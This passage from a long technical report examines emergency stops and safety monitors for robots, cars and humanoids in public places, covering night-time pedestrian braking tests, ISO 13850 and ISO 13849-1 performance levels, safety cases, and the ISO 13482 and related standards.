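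In the 12 runs compared, the car's speed varied about six times as much before failures as before successes. This does not prove that unsteady speed caused the failures, but ordinary drivers hold their speed less steadily than test drivers, so the standard tests may be too favourable. The audible warning typically came about a second before the brakes engaged, less than the 1.5 seconds allowed here for a person to react.

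Pedestrians are harder to detect at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. They compared three levels of street lighting and four outfits: black, white, a reflective running jacket, and black with reflective strips at the joints.

| Car (2023 model) | Trials | Trials that ended in a collision | Average speed reduction |
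|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

Of the 167 trials, 59% ended in a collision. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the mannequin with reflective strips in any lighting. The Honda did not slow for the reflective jacket either. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person, but on dark clothing they may break up the outline that the software is designed to detect.

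The researchers chose difficult conditions, so the 59% is not a collision rate for ordinary roads. Their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). But earlier research had found no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

Newer cars do better. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) covers four cars from model years 2024 and 2025, also at 40 km/h. At night they avoided 60% of collisions, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests. Dressing the mannequin in high-visibility clothing at night improved the result in some cases, but in others it led to the car not detecting the mannequin at all.

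Driverless cars carry more sensors than these models, but outsiders can seldom tell how much safety margin they leave. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (4 m) of a two-year-old who had fallen on a San Francisco crossing. Her father called it a near miss, and Waymo said the car would not have hit her. Whether it was a near miss depends on when the car detected her and how hard it then had to brake, as well as on the distance.

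### A monitor that replaces unsafe commands

An independent monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. If the command would break a safety rule, the monitor substitutes a safe one, such as a lower speed or a stop. The monitor can be small enough to verify, unlike a large AI model that controls the robot.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, survey several designs. One lets a command through only if the machine could still reach a safe state afterwards. Another switches to a simple, verified backup controller before the machine leaves the range of states from which the backup can recover. A third uses a control barrier function, a quantity b that is positive while the machine is safe. The monitor chooses the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

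db/dt ≥ −κb

where κ is a constant. As b approaches zero, it may only fall more and more slowly. Let b be the distance d to a standing person minus the distance d₀ at which the robot must stop. A robot approaching at speed v reduces b at the rate v, so the rule becomes v ≤ κ(d − d₀), which is the same straight line that the factory robots follow. With the pavement robot's values, κ is 0.72 per second. If its main program requests 1.5 m/s when someone is 1.5 m away, the monitor allows 0.78 m/s.

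A computer can check the logic of such rules. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for factory robots that assigns a fixed action to each level of risk, and gives machine-checked proofs that the monitor selects the right one. The paper also tests the monitor on seven example situations, from a robot working alone to an emergency. The proofs guarantee that the monitor responds correctly to the distance, speed and force readings it receives, but not that those readings are correct.

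There can also be no safe command for a monitor to choose. If a pedestrian steps out 2 m in front of a fast car, even the best command leads to a collision. A walking humanoid can also have no safe command in mid-step, so its monitor has to intervene early.

### Do safeguards share the machine's blind spots?

Automatic stops act faster than people, but they may fail for the same reason as the system they guard. If the main program and the emergency brake use the same camera, and a pedestrian's coat blends into the background, neither will react. Engineers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said clothing colour causes perception software to miss pedestrians partly or entirely. Gao, Gautam and colleagues add that an outdated position estimate can mislead both the main program and its monitor.

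People and sensors have different blind spots. Reflective strips that confuse a camera help a human driver, and an attendant may realise that a frightened child is about to run. Memmesheimer and colleagues describe dangers that do not involve a collision with a person, such as a litter robot picking up someone's medical supplies or knocking over a charcoal grill and scattering embers. A bystander would understand either danger at once, while a distance sensor detects only that something is there.

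Supporters of automatic safeguards reply that different sensors and simple rules reduce the overlap. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) provides some evidence for this. A laser sensor reliably detected reflective vests up to about 3.6 m away, and the orchard robot needed at most 1.4 m to stop. Reflective strips like those that made two cars fail give this sensor an especially strong signal.

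Adding a second kind of sensor does not guarantee that the two work independently, though. Two of the three SUVs in the night tests had radar as well as cameras, and two of the three did not respond to the reflective strips, so at least one of the SUVs that failed had both sensors. Its software may have needed the camera to confirm that the radar echo was a person, in which case the radar could not have made up for a camera failure.

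As with stop channels that share a part, even a modest overlap between the failures of the main program and those of the safeguard cancels much of the benefit. Suppose the main program misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate scanner misses one in 100. If the misses were independent, both systems would miss one pedestrian in 100,000. But if a fifth of the program's misses happen in conditions that also make the scanner fail, both miss about one in 5,000. A designer should therefore test the safeguard on cases where the main program has failed, as well as on ordinary pedestrians.

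Simple rules also have drawbacks. In crowded workspaces, flat laser scanning works less well when people or equipment block the beam. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) addresses this with a trained model that predicts possible collisions from three-dimensional sensor data and chooses between normal speed, reduced speed and a protective stop. This may cover more of the space, but the model is less simple than a scanner and therefore harder to check.

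### A crowd pressing against a slow robot

A delivery robot on a pavement outside a stadium after a match may be surrounded by people less than half a metre away. The separation rule then requires it to stand still. This simple rule protects against collisions without any judgement about who the people are, and it still works if the camera's software can no longer count them.

The robot has trouble leaving the crowd. Each time a gap opens, it moves a few centimetres and stops again. To get it through, an operator might shrink the protective field and rely on low speed for safety. At 0.1 m/s, a 40 kg robot has only 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, but if its wheels grip well, its motors could still push with more than 200 newtons. If the crowd has pinned someone in place, that steady push is more dangerous to them than the impact.

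Adding different sensors does little to solve this, because the crowd affects all of them. When a child falls beside the robot, the scanner is already detecting people on that side, the bumper is already registering pressure, and the camera's view may be full of coats. All three can work perfectly and still give the same readings as before the fall.

A steward could notice the child, ask people to step back and keep the robot where it is. This takes several seconds, which is acceptable because the automatic stop has already halted the robot. After a few interrupted attempts to move, the robot should therefore stay stopped until a person has checked the space around it and decided that it is safe to continue. Neither the automatic stop nor the steward can prevent the crowd from pushing somebody over a stationary robot, so the operator should keep robots away from the stadium at the end of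 a match.

### Handing over to a person

A machine that requests help while moving has less room left the longer it waits. Gao, Gautam and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a safe waiting behaviour if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin. This margin is the time left before the machine must act on its own to avoid the danger.

Suppose the pavement robot is 4 m from a kerb and cannot detect whether the crossing signal is green. It needs 0.86 m to stop, so it has to start braking within 3.1 m, or about 2.1 seconds. A supervisor who takes 5.7 seconds to answer, like the remote assistant in the earlier example, will be too late. The robot should stop at the kerb and then request help. To keep moving while it waited, it would have to send the request at least 9.4 m before the kerb, and it would still have to brake if no answer came.

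The machine also has to be able to stay in its waiting state for longer than a supervisor is likely to take to answer. A wheeled robot on level ground can wait for hours, but a drone with enough charge to hover for four minutes cannot wait for a supervisor who may take ten. It has to start landing while it still has enough charge to finish.

Automatic safeguards should stay on when a person takes over. Cellina and colleagues told their test drivers to steer as little as possible, because a car may hold back its emergency braking if it detects steering and treats the driver as in control. Holding back the braking keeps the car from working against the driver, but it removes protection from a driver who has grabbed the wheel without seeing the obstacle. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a better arrangement for a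 slow machine. Users steer a home robot with muscle signals, and a laser-based monitor still slows its base to a stop as it nears an obstacle.

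## How safety standards rate an emergency stop

ISO 13850 specifies how an emergency stop must work, from the press of the button to the reset. Engineers use ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 to calculate how often the parts behind the button will fail. Neither calculation accounts for the person who has to press the button, so a stop with the highest grade under either standard can still come too late.

### What ISO 13850 requires

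The main rules are in clause 4.1.1 of the 2015 edition. The right-hand column applies them to machines in public places.

| Rule | Consequence in a public place |
|---|---|
| One human action starts the stop | A button qualifies, but an app that someone first has to unlock does not |
| The stop is available at all times | It also has to work under remote control and during maintenance |
| It overrides all other functions | A dance routine may not delay it |
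| It stays in force until someone resets it by hand | No start command works before the reset, and the reset does not start the machine |
| It creates no additional hazards | The machine may not fall on anyone or roll away |
| Nobody has to consider the effects before pressing | The designer has to consider them in advance |

The emergency stop takes priority over other functions, but ISO does not allow it to impair other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. If a humanoid has a function that opens its arms to release someone, that function must still work after a stop. Some equipment, such as a braking device or a magnet that holds a load, may also have to keep running.

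ISO also notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start, so pressing the button is not enough to protect a technician reaching into a robot's wheels. ISO's October 2025 draft of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, calls for machines that people can disconnect from their power supply and lock in the disconnected position. Any stored energy also has to be released or contained.

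*ISO13850*, a guide from the switch manufacturer IDEC, quotes the rules for the button. It must be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text or symbols. IDEC explains that a worker might hesitate over words in an unfamiliar language. This makes sense in a factory, where everyone learns the colours, but a pedestrian may never have learned them, so the word "STOP" on Boston's escalator buttons probably helps more people than it confuses.

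A hand-operated button should be between 0.6 and 1.7 m above the floor, but a low delivery robot may not be tall enough for that. The standard also suggests placing buttons away from busy areas to prevent accidental presses, which is impossible on a robot that drives through a crowd. Most of these points are recommendations, so a designer can depart from them for good reason.

If a remote control has an emergency stop, at least one other stop device must always be available on the machine. People must also be able to tell whether a remote is working, for instance by a light in the button or a cover over it. Otherwise, an attendant at a show with several robots could pick up a remote that is not connected to anything.

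The instructions must tell people to find out why someone pressed the button before releasing it. The draft of ISO 12100 would allow a reset only at the place where the stop command came from. For a button on the robot, that means sending someone to look at it. But a supervisor who stopped the robot from a control centre could also reset it from there, without being able to see underneath it.

### Why it may not replace other safeguards

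ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary protective measure and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards. A designer should first remove hazards by changing the machine, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn people about the remaining risk. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains that complementary measures such as the emergency stop should take effect when the guards and protective devices have failed or somebody has bypassed them.

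The practical reason for this order is that the danger already exists by the time anyone wants to press the button. At a humanoid robot show, an attendant with a button therefore cannot make up for a missing barrier.

Uber's reliance on the operator in Tempe was the same mistake in a road vehicle, to which ISO 13850 was not meant to apply.

If no proven sensor exists for a new kind of machine, the developer can still slow the machine down or keep people farther away instead of relying on an alert attendant. If neither is possible, the machine is not ready to work among the public.

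### A walking humanoid and a car on a motorway

Cutting the power to a walking humanoid breaks the rule that an emergency stop must not create additional hazards, because the robot can fall on someone. A controlled stop can also break this rule if the robot has no clear floor for its next step.

ISO also requires the stop to work without further intervention, so a humanoid that sits down by itself fits this requirement better than one that has to keep standing until someone arrives.

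The rule that people shouldn't have to weigh the effects before pressing the stop is just as hard to satisfy. A spectator who knows that the robot might fall has to judge whether the fall or its moving arms would be more dangerous to the child beside it. Someone who doesn't know this may press the stop without hesitating, but that doesn't make the child any safer.

On a motorway, the danger of stopping suddenly is being hit from behind. Suppose a passenger presses the stop button in a driverless car at 110 km/h, and the car brakes at 7 m/s². A second car is following one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The second car hits the first at a closing speed of 38 km/h. Braking at 2 m/s² would give the second driver enough time, but the first car would take 15 seconds and 233 m to stop, and would then be stationary in a traffic lane.

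ISO (2015) exempts machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The draft of ISO 12100 advises designers to question whether an emergency stop is the best solution if it would unavoidably create new hazards. Exempting an autonomous car entirely would go too far, though, because an emergency stop could still prevent an injury in a car park.

One button could brake the car hard at walking pace and make it pull over at motorway speed. The passenger would only have to press it, without choosing between the two. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to start functions other than stopping, but does not specify how they should work.

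This solution moves the decision from the passenger to the car, which then needs working steering and sensors to carry it out. The car can choose wrongly, as in the Cruise accident, so the choice should depend on simple facts, such as the car's speed and whether it has just hit something.

### The review that began in 2025

ISO reviews its standards every five years. It confirmed ISO 13850 without changes on 10 December 2020, and the next review began on 15 October 2025. ISO's catalogue lists the standard at stage 90.60, when members receive a summary of the review. The catalogue shows no decision to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard, so the 2015 edition remains in force.

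The wording on emergency stops in the draft of ISO 12100 could still change. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that the second draft received a negative vote and that the working group then went through many comments.

### Performance levels and failure rates

ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function from a to e by how often it fails dangerously. An emergency stop fails dangerously when the machine keeps running after someone has pressed the button. A fault that stops the machine needlessly does not count. The 2023 edition calls the failure rate PFH instead of PFHD, but according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the change has no technical effect.

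IEC 62061 uses a parallel scale of safety integrity levels (SILs). The table assumes the machine runs all year, which is 8,760 hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour (PFHD) | One failure in about | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
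| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | More than 1,140 years | 3 |

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to reach at least level c or SIL 1. SIL 1 is the less strict minimum because it also covers the failure rates of level b. A stop that just reaches SIL 1 can fail about three times as often as one that just reaches level c.

Dangerous failures at level c are rare on any one machine, but they add up across a fleet. A company with 1,000 robots running around the clock would have between 9 and 26 dangerous failures of the stop each year. A failure can hurt someone only if a person then needs the stop, so the company has a chance to find the fault first.

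### Choosing the required level

Designers can use a risk graph, a short series of choices, to determine the required level for an automatic safeguard. They assume the safeguard has failed, then judge whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether those people could avoid the harm.

On a busy pavement, exposure is frequent. Hauke and colleagues explain that exposure counts as frequent if it occurs more than once every 15 minutes, whether the same person or different people are exposed. If the robot comes from behind, avoiding the harm may be rated "scarcely possible", since DGUV lists poor perceptibility as sufficient grounds for that rating.

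The graph then gives level c if the expected injury is a bruise and level e if it is a broken hip. ISO acknowledges that such estimates vary because the criteria are subjective. Since elderly people use pavements, a designer should assume a broken hip unless the robot is very light and slow.

By this reasoning, a robot's protective stop may need performance level e while its emergency stop needs only c. The gap is acceptable if the emergency stop is a last resort that backs up a reliable scanner. It is harder to justify if the robot detects people with ordinary cameras that have no performance level, because people may need the emergency stop more often.

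A designer can often close the gap cheaply by running the emergency stop through the same circuits as the automatic safeguards. On a paper-cutting machine that Hauke and colleagues describe, an emergency stop built this way reaches level e if its button has two channels. The shared circuits have to be reliable, because a fault in them could disable both kinds of stop.

### From components to a performance level

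A designer needs to know the architecture of each part of the stop, how long its components last, how well it detects faults, and how well it resists common-cause failures.

**Architecture.** ISO 13849-1 divides architectures into five categories.

| Category | Design | Highest level it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel with ordinary components | b |
| 1 | One channel with well-tried components | c |
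| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | d |
| 3 | Two channels, so that a single fault does not disable the stop | e, though usually d |
| 4 | Two channels, with nearly all faults detected before they can add up | e |

A channel is a complete path from the button to the motors' power. In category 2, the tests must detect at least 60% of dangerous failures and run at least 100 times as often as people use the stop, or immediately when someone uses it. Category 1 requires well-tried components. DGUV notes that complex components do not qualify, which excludes a robot's main computer.

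**Component life.** The measure is the mean time to a dangerous failure, or MTTFD. For a switch that wears out, it depends on how often the switch operates:

MTTFD = B10D/(0.1 × n)

B10D is the number of operations after which 10% of the switches have failed dangerously, and n is the number of operations per year. A power switch with a B10D of 2 million has an MTTFD of about 5,500 years if it operates 10 times a day. If the robot's scanner triggers it once a minute for 16 hours a day, the MTTFD falls to 57 years, and the switch needs replacing after less than six years. Frequent stops for pedestrians can therefore wear out a robot's emergency stop even if nobody presses the button.

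For a single channel without fault detection, the failure rate is 1/(8,760 × MTTFD). The standard caps MTTFD for such a channel at 100 years, so the lowest rate it can be given is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or level c. An emergency stop can therefore meet the minimum in ISO 13850 with one good channel and no fault detection.

**Fault detection.** Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects. If one of two channels fails undetected, the stop depends on the other channel alone. Some faults show up only when the circuit operates. In an example from DGUV, monitoring that relies on this can count as 99% coverage only if it happens at least once a month, and counts as none if it happens less than once a year. A delivery robot's button may go unpressed for years, so the operator should test it regularly, ideally at the start of each shift.

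In a design with two channels, a common cause such as water, heat or a voltage surge can disable both at once. Designers earn points for countermeasures, such as separating the cables, and need at least 65.

Finally, the designer adds up the failure rates of all the parts that have to work. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a machine with 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 motors. The calculation includes one button, because a person presses only one. It also includes the motors that endanger someone standing in the most dangerous place.

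A humanoid has many motors within reach of a bystander. If a controlled stop depends on 30 joint drives, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the drives alone have a combined failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That limits the stop to level d, although each drive would reach level e by itself.

### The Siemens reference circuit

Ding and colleagues cite the figures for a conventional Siemens emergency stop, which cuts the power to a machine. All rates in the table are in billionths (10⁻⁹) per hour.

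| Part | Components | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.906 | 0.119 |
| Evaluation | Input module (1.00), safety controller (2.00), output module (2.00) | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Reaction | Two monitored power switches | 1.45 | 7.30 |
| Total | | 7.35 | 12.4 |

A total of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years, which is well within level e. The electronics account for about two-thirds of the total, and the button and power switches account for the rest.

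By the IEC calculation, the same circuit fails once in about 9,200 years. Most of the difference comes from the power switches, whose failure rate is five times as high under the IEC calculation as under the ISO method. This is consistent with the IEC calculation's assumption that common causes account for 10% of dangerous failures, compared with about 2% in the ISO method. The ISO method gives a higher failure rate for the button, probably because the standard caps the mean time to dangerous failure of a category 4 channel at 2,500 years, however rarely anyone presses the button. Both methods give the circuit their highest grade, so the exact number of years matters little.

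The figure is an average rate of dangerous failure while the components are still fit for use, typically 20 years, so it does not mean that a circuit will last 15,500 years. In a fleet of 1,000 machines with this circuit, one stop would fail dangerously about every 15 or 16 years.

The figures apply only to these components and this way of stopping, so the Siemens humanoid cell described earlier has no comparable total.

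### The person is missing from the calculation

The Siemens calculation starts at the button, so it leaves out the person who has to press it. Suppose that people need a stop ten times a year and press too late one time in ten, an error rate chosen only for illustration. Someone would then press too late about once a year, while the circuit fails once in 15,500 years.

The human failure rate is measured per demand, meaning each time the stop is needed, whereas PFHD counts failures per hour, whether or not anybody needs the stop. Comparing them requires an assumption about how often the stop is needed. The next table is also based on the assumptions that a fault in the circuit stays hidden until someone needs the stop, and that the operator then repairs it.

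| Stop needed | Person is too late | Circuit fails | Share of demands on which the circuit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a year | Once a year | Once in 15,500 years | 1 in 155,000 |
| Once a year | Once in 10 years | Once in 15,500 years | 1 in 15,500 |
| Once in 10 years | Once in 100 years | Once in 15,500 years | 1 in 1,550 |

If people need the stop less often, there are fewer occasions when they press it too late, but the circuit's failure rate per hour stays the same. The circuit has longer to develop a hidden fault between uses, so one is more likely to be present each time the stop is needed. ISO 13849-1 covers only safety functions needed more than once a year. For functions needed less often, it refers designers to IEC 61508, which also provides for ratings by the probability of failure on demand.

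In the example with ten demands a year, replacing a circuit at the weak end of level c with the Siemens circuit would prevent one failed stop in about 38 years. Halving the share of late presses would prevent one every two years. Spending on a better-placed button or a second attendant would therefore prevent far more failed stops than spending the same money on a higher performance level.

Leaving the person out of the rating is defensible, because a manufacturer can test a switch but cannot know who will stand beside the machine. A single human error rate for attendants, commuters and children would be meaningless, and nobody has to rely on such a rate as long as the emergency stop only supplements other safeguards. The omission becomes dangerous when a company advertises a "level e emergency stop" as if the grade described the chance of preventing an injury.

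The failure rate also excludes mistakes in the design. Even perfect components would not have prevented the Cruise dragging, for example. ISO 13849-1 has rules for planning, software and testing to reduce such mistakes, but it has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence and does not cover IT security. ISO points out that most of the standard's content is based on stationary machines in factories, although it does not exclude other machines.

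### How engineers test and validate a stop

Validation means checking that the finished stop does what its specification requires and that the specification suits the danger. The specification therefore has to be written first, and DGUV lists its contents, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for a restart.

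Engineers then combine analysis with tests. In the analysis, they check the calculation and go through lists of possible faults to see what each would do. Whatever the category, they also need at least a functional test. For a pavement robot with a two-channel stop, the tests could look like this:

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Press the button at full speed, with the heaviest load, on the steepest slope | The robot stops within the specified time and stays in place |
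| Send a start command while the stop is in force | Nothing moves |
| Release the button | Nothing moves until a separate start command arrives |
| Disable one channel, then press the button | The robot stops and refuses to restart |
| Interrupt and restore the power during a stop | The robot remains stopped |
| Repeat the tests under remote control and in maintenance mode | The results are the same |

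A humanoid needs further tests that trigger the stop at different points in its step and with different loads in its hands. Even one fall shows that the stop can create a new hazard.

Tests of this kind reveal design faults but cannot confirm a very low failure rate. Engineers would have to observe about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a stop's dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 robots running around the clock would need 125 days to do this, and more than three years to show that the rate is below the upper limit for level e. Designers therefore calculate the rate from component data, and the accuracy of the result depends on those data and the assumed conditions of use.

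At least part of the validation also has to be repeated after a relevant change. For example, a software update that delays the start of braking by half a second does not change the failure rate, but the pavement robot travels another 75 cm before it stops.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The performance level is one piece of that evidence. The argument also has to cover the people, the surroundings and the state the machine ends up in.

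Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots past a primary school and claims that passers-by can stop a robot before it hits anyone. It has to show that strangers recognise the button and reach it in time, that the circuit works, that the robot brakes quickly enough and that it doesn't roll away afterwards. The calculation under ISO 13849-1 supports only the claim that the circuit works. To show that strangers recognise the button and reach it in time, the company would need a trial with people who have never seen the robot.

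If such a trial showed that people take 3 seconds to press the button, the claim would fail at normal speed, even if the button had a higher performance level. With 1 m of free distance, the pavement robot in the earlier calculations could travel at no more than 1.1 km/h. The company would have to base its argument on the scanner and a lower speed limit, and keep the button for cases in which the robot has already touched someone.

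A company usually writes the safety case for its own product, so it can choose favourable evidence, and a long document can hide a weak assumption. An independent reviewer should therefore look for ways the argument could be wrong, and the company should revise the safety case after incidents and whenever the robot's surroundings change. For example, a robot that moves from a quiet campus to the street outside a stadium keeps its performance level but needs a new safety case.

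## Which safety standards cover machines in public places

A company that writes a safety case for its robot also has to know which standard covers the robot. Each product standard covers one kind of machine and takes precedence where it differs from a general standard such as ISO 13850, according to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). A manufacturer therefore cannot tell exactly what its emergency stop has to do until it finds the right product standard, and for some machines in public places none fits well.

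| Machine | Standard | Stopping or override | Public places | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, security and household robots | ISO 13482 | Has a clause on stopping and builds on ISO 13850 | Partly | 2014 edition in force, successor at final draft |
| Consumer and commercial robots | UL 3300 | Product tests include safe movement near people | Yes | Published |
| Pavement robots | ISO 4448 | No stopping time or distance in its overview | Yes | Overview published in 2024, more parts planned |
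| Large floor-cleaning robots | IEC 63327 | Separate rules for cleaning machines that drive themselves | Yes | Published in 2021 |
| Driverless cars | UL 4600 | A safety case that covers faults, but no particular stop control | Yes | Third edition, 2023 |
| Drones | ISO 21384-3 | Emergency procedures for the operator | Yes | Second edition, 2023 |
| Mobile robots in industry | ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Written for sites with trained people | No | Part 1 reaffirmed in 2026 |
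| Mobile robots in industry | ISO 26058-1 | Nothing made public yet | No | Working draft |
| Balancing robots in industry | ISO 25785-1 | Nothing made public yet | No | Committee draft |
| Humanoids in China | Six national standards | Recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people | Probably | In force from 1 April 2027 |

### ISO 13482 and service robots

ISO 13482 comes closest to a general standard for robots that work among people. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, which fetch things or give information, and robots that support a person's movements or carry people. It excludes toys, medical and industrial robots, flying and swimming robots, military and "public force" robots, and anything faster than 20 km/h.

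A delivery robot fits best in the mobile servant robot category. Even Serve Robotics' third-generation model, at 17.7 km/h, stays under the standard's speed limit. The standard probably also covers a private security robot such as the K5, but it does not cover a police robot.

The 20 km/h limit only defines which robots the standard covers and does not mean that 20 km/h is safe near people. At that speed, a robot with the same brakes and delays as the pavement robot in the earlier calculations would travel about 17 m before a human-triggered stop brought it to rest.

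About three pages of ISO 13482 cover stopping. Separate clauses cover restarting, speed control, limits on where the robot may go, stability and wrong autonomous decisions. The standard also lists ISO 13850 among the documents needed to apply it. A robot built to ISO 13482 is therefore also subject to the general rules for emergency stops in ISO 13850, except where ISO 13482 departs from them.

According to a footnote, designers who use the separation distances in ISO 13855 have to consider whether those distances suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. This helps an elderly person whose household robot brings her medicine, but it does less for the toddler at the Stanford Shopping Center, who was not an intended user of the security robot.

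### The EPFL critique

Salvini and colleagues at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, criticised ISO 13482 for leaving out people like that toddler, even though robots were already informing visitors, transporting objects, carrying people and patrolling for security in public places. They named three properties of public places that each affect emergency stops: crowds, social norms and misbehaviour.

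In a crowd, other people may hide the person in danger from both the robot's sensors and anyone who could press the stop button. The robot may also have no free space to brake. A household robot's designer can make a reasonable guess at how many people will be in the kitchen, but the number of people in a public place is harder to predict.

If a robot breaks a social norm by coming too close, a pedestrian may step off the kerb to avoid it and into the path of a bicycle. The robot has not touched anyone, so its bumper does not trigger a stop, and neither does a scanner that covers only a small area in front of the wheels.

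Misbehaviour includes blocking a robot, climbing on it, kicking it and pressing its stop button as a joke. A robot company cannot discipline members of the public for this the way an employer can discipline workers. The robot has to remain safe after a kick, and its stop button has to work even if someone has bent the panel around it.

A defender of ISO 13482 could reply that it already covers these things indirectly, because it applies to conditions that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A crowd at a railway station is foreseeable, so the manufacturer has to assess that risk whether or not the text mentions crowds.

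The reply is correct, but it leaves the hard decisions to each manufacturer. One company might assume that people will stay half a metre away from its robot, while another assumes that children will hang on to it, and both could claim to have followed the standard. A common test, such as stopping for a child who steps out from behind an adult, would let buyers compare the two robots. Salvini and colleagues proposed either filling the gaps in ISO 13482 or writing a new standard for public places.

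### Does the revision answer it?

The second edition, retitled *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal, professional and commercial applications. This makes delivery and security robots easier to classify, since the label "personal care robot" never suited them. According to ISO, the draft reached stage 50.00 on 24 July 2025, meaning that ISO had received the final text or registered it for formal approval. It has been at that stage for more than 16 months. Until ISO publishes it, the 2014 edition remains in force.

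ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is the draft that national members voted on that year. Its general safety requirements have headings on collisions, physical contact, autonomous decisions, navigation, power failure and people's awareness of robots. None of the headings mentions crowds, social norms or misbehaviour. Much of the list resembles the 2014 edition, which already had clauses on wrong autonomous decisions and on people who fail to notice a robot. The draft gives a fair idea of the structure, but the wording on bystanders may have changed since the vote.

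A requirement for bystanders could still appear under a general heading such as "Collisions". But on this evidence, the revision looks like a partial answer at best, because it covers more kinds of robots but doesn't treat public places as a separate subject.

The 2024 draft may also open a new gap, because ISO states in its scope that it contains no requirements for service robots taking part in road traffic, or for carrying people with them. A delivery robot takes part in road traffic whenever it crosses a street, as the Starship robot did in Tallinn before the bus hit it. If the final text keeps this exclusion, a manufacturer could follow the standard on the pavement but have no requirements for where the robot should stop once it has left the kerb.

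### Standards that exclude the public

The American standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI/A3 R15.08, has three parts, one each for the robot's manufacturer, the company that installs it and the company that uses it. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, describes part 1 as mainly for industrial sites where people have been trained to work safely with the robots. "Industrial" here includes laboratories and warehouses. The 2026 reaffirmation left the technical content unchanged from 2020.

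ISO is preparing an international counterpart, ISO 26058-1. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*. The working draft is at stage 20.60, the close of a comment period, and must still pass through committee and a vote of national members before publication. Its stop requirements can therefore still change a great deal.

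A separate draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers humanoids and other robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for it in BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the existing standards were not enough because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. Companies were already using balancing robots at their sites at the time of the proposal.

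The draft has since reached stage 30.20, at which committee members comment on it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines the robots it covers as ones that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. That definition includes the condition behind the fail-passive gap, but ISO has not made public how such a robot should respond to an emergency stop. The committee will have to address the order in which a robot stops, lowers itself and switches off.

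Its decision will not directly protect an audience in a shopping centre, because the draft excludes non-industrial places. The draft also excludes any robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Both exclusions may have applied to the humanoid that kicked a girl in Xiangyang, which was in a museum and, by her mother's account, was under a staff member's control as it approached.

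For robots elsewhere, ISO 25785-1 refers readers to ISO 13482, which has a clause on stability control. The 2024 draft of its successor has headings on robots that become unstable while travelling, carrying loads or colliding with something. A manufacturer of performing humanoids could start with these, but a requirement to stay stable in normal use does not specify what the robot should do when someone presses the emergency stop mid-step.

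Another working draft, ISO 25874, is meant to collect safety requirements that industrial and service robots have in common. It excludes robots that ISO 13482 already covers, so it would not directly close the gap for delivery robots. Like the two drafts for industry, it also excludes commercial floor-cleaning robots, which have their own standard, IEC 63327. A cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same supermarket aisle may therefore follow different rules.

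### Shops, pavements, roads and the air

UL 3300 is a North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It treats the robot as a consumer or commercial product that must not cause fires, electric shocks or injuries. Because it covers entertainment robots, it suits a dancing humanoid better than the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers robots that typically perform tasks to improve their users' quality of life. A robot that passed the tests while walking would still need separate evidence that it could perform a martial-arts routine safely.

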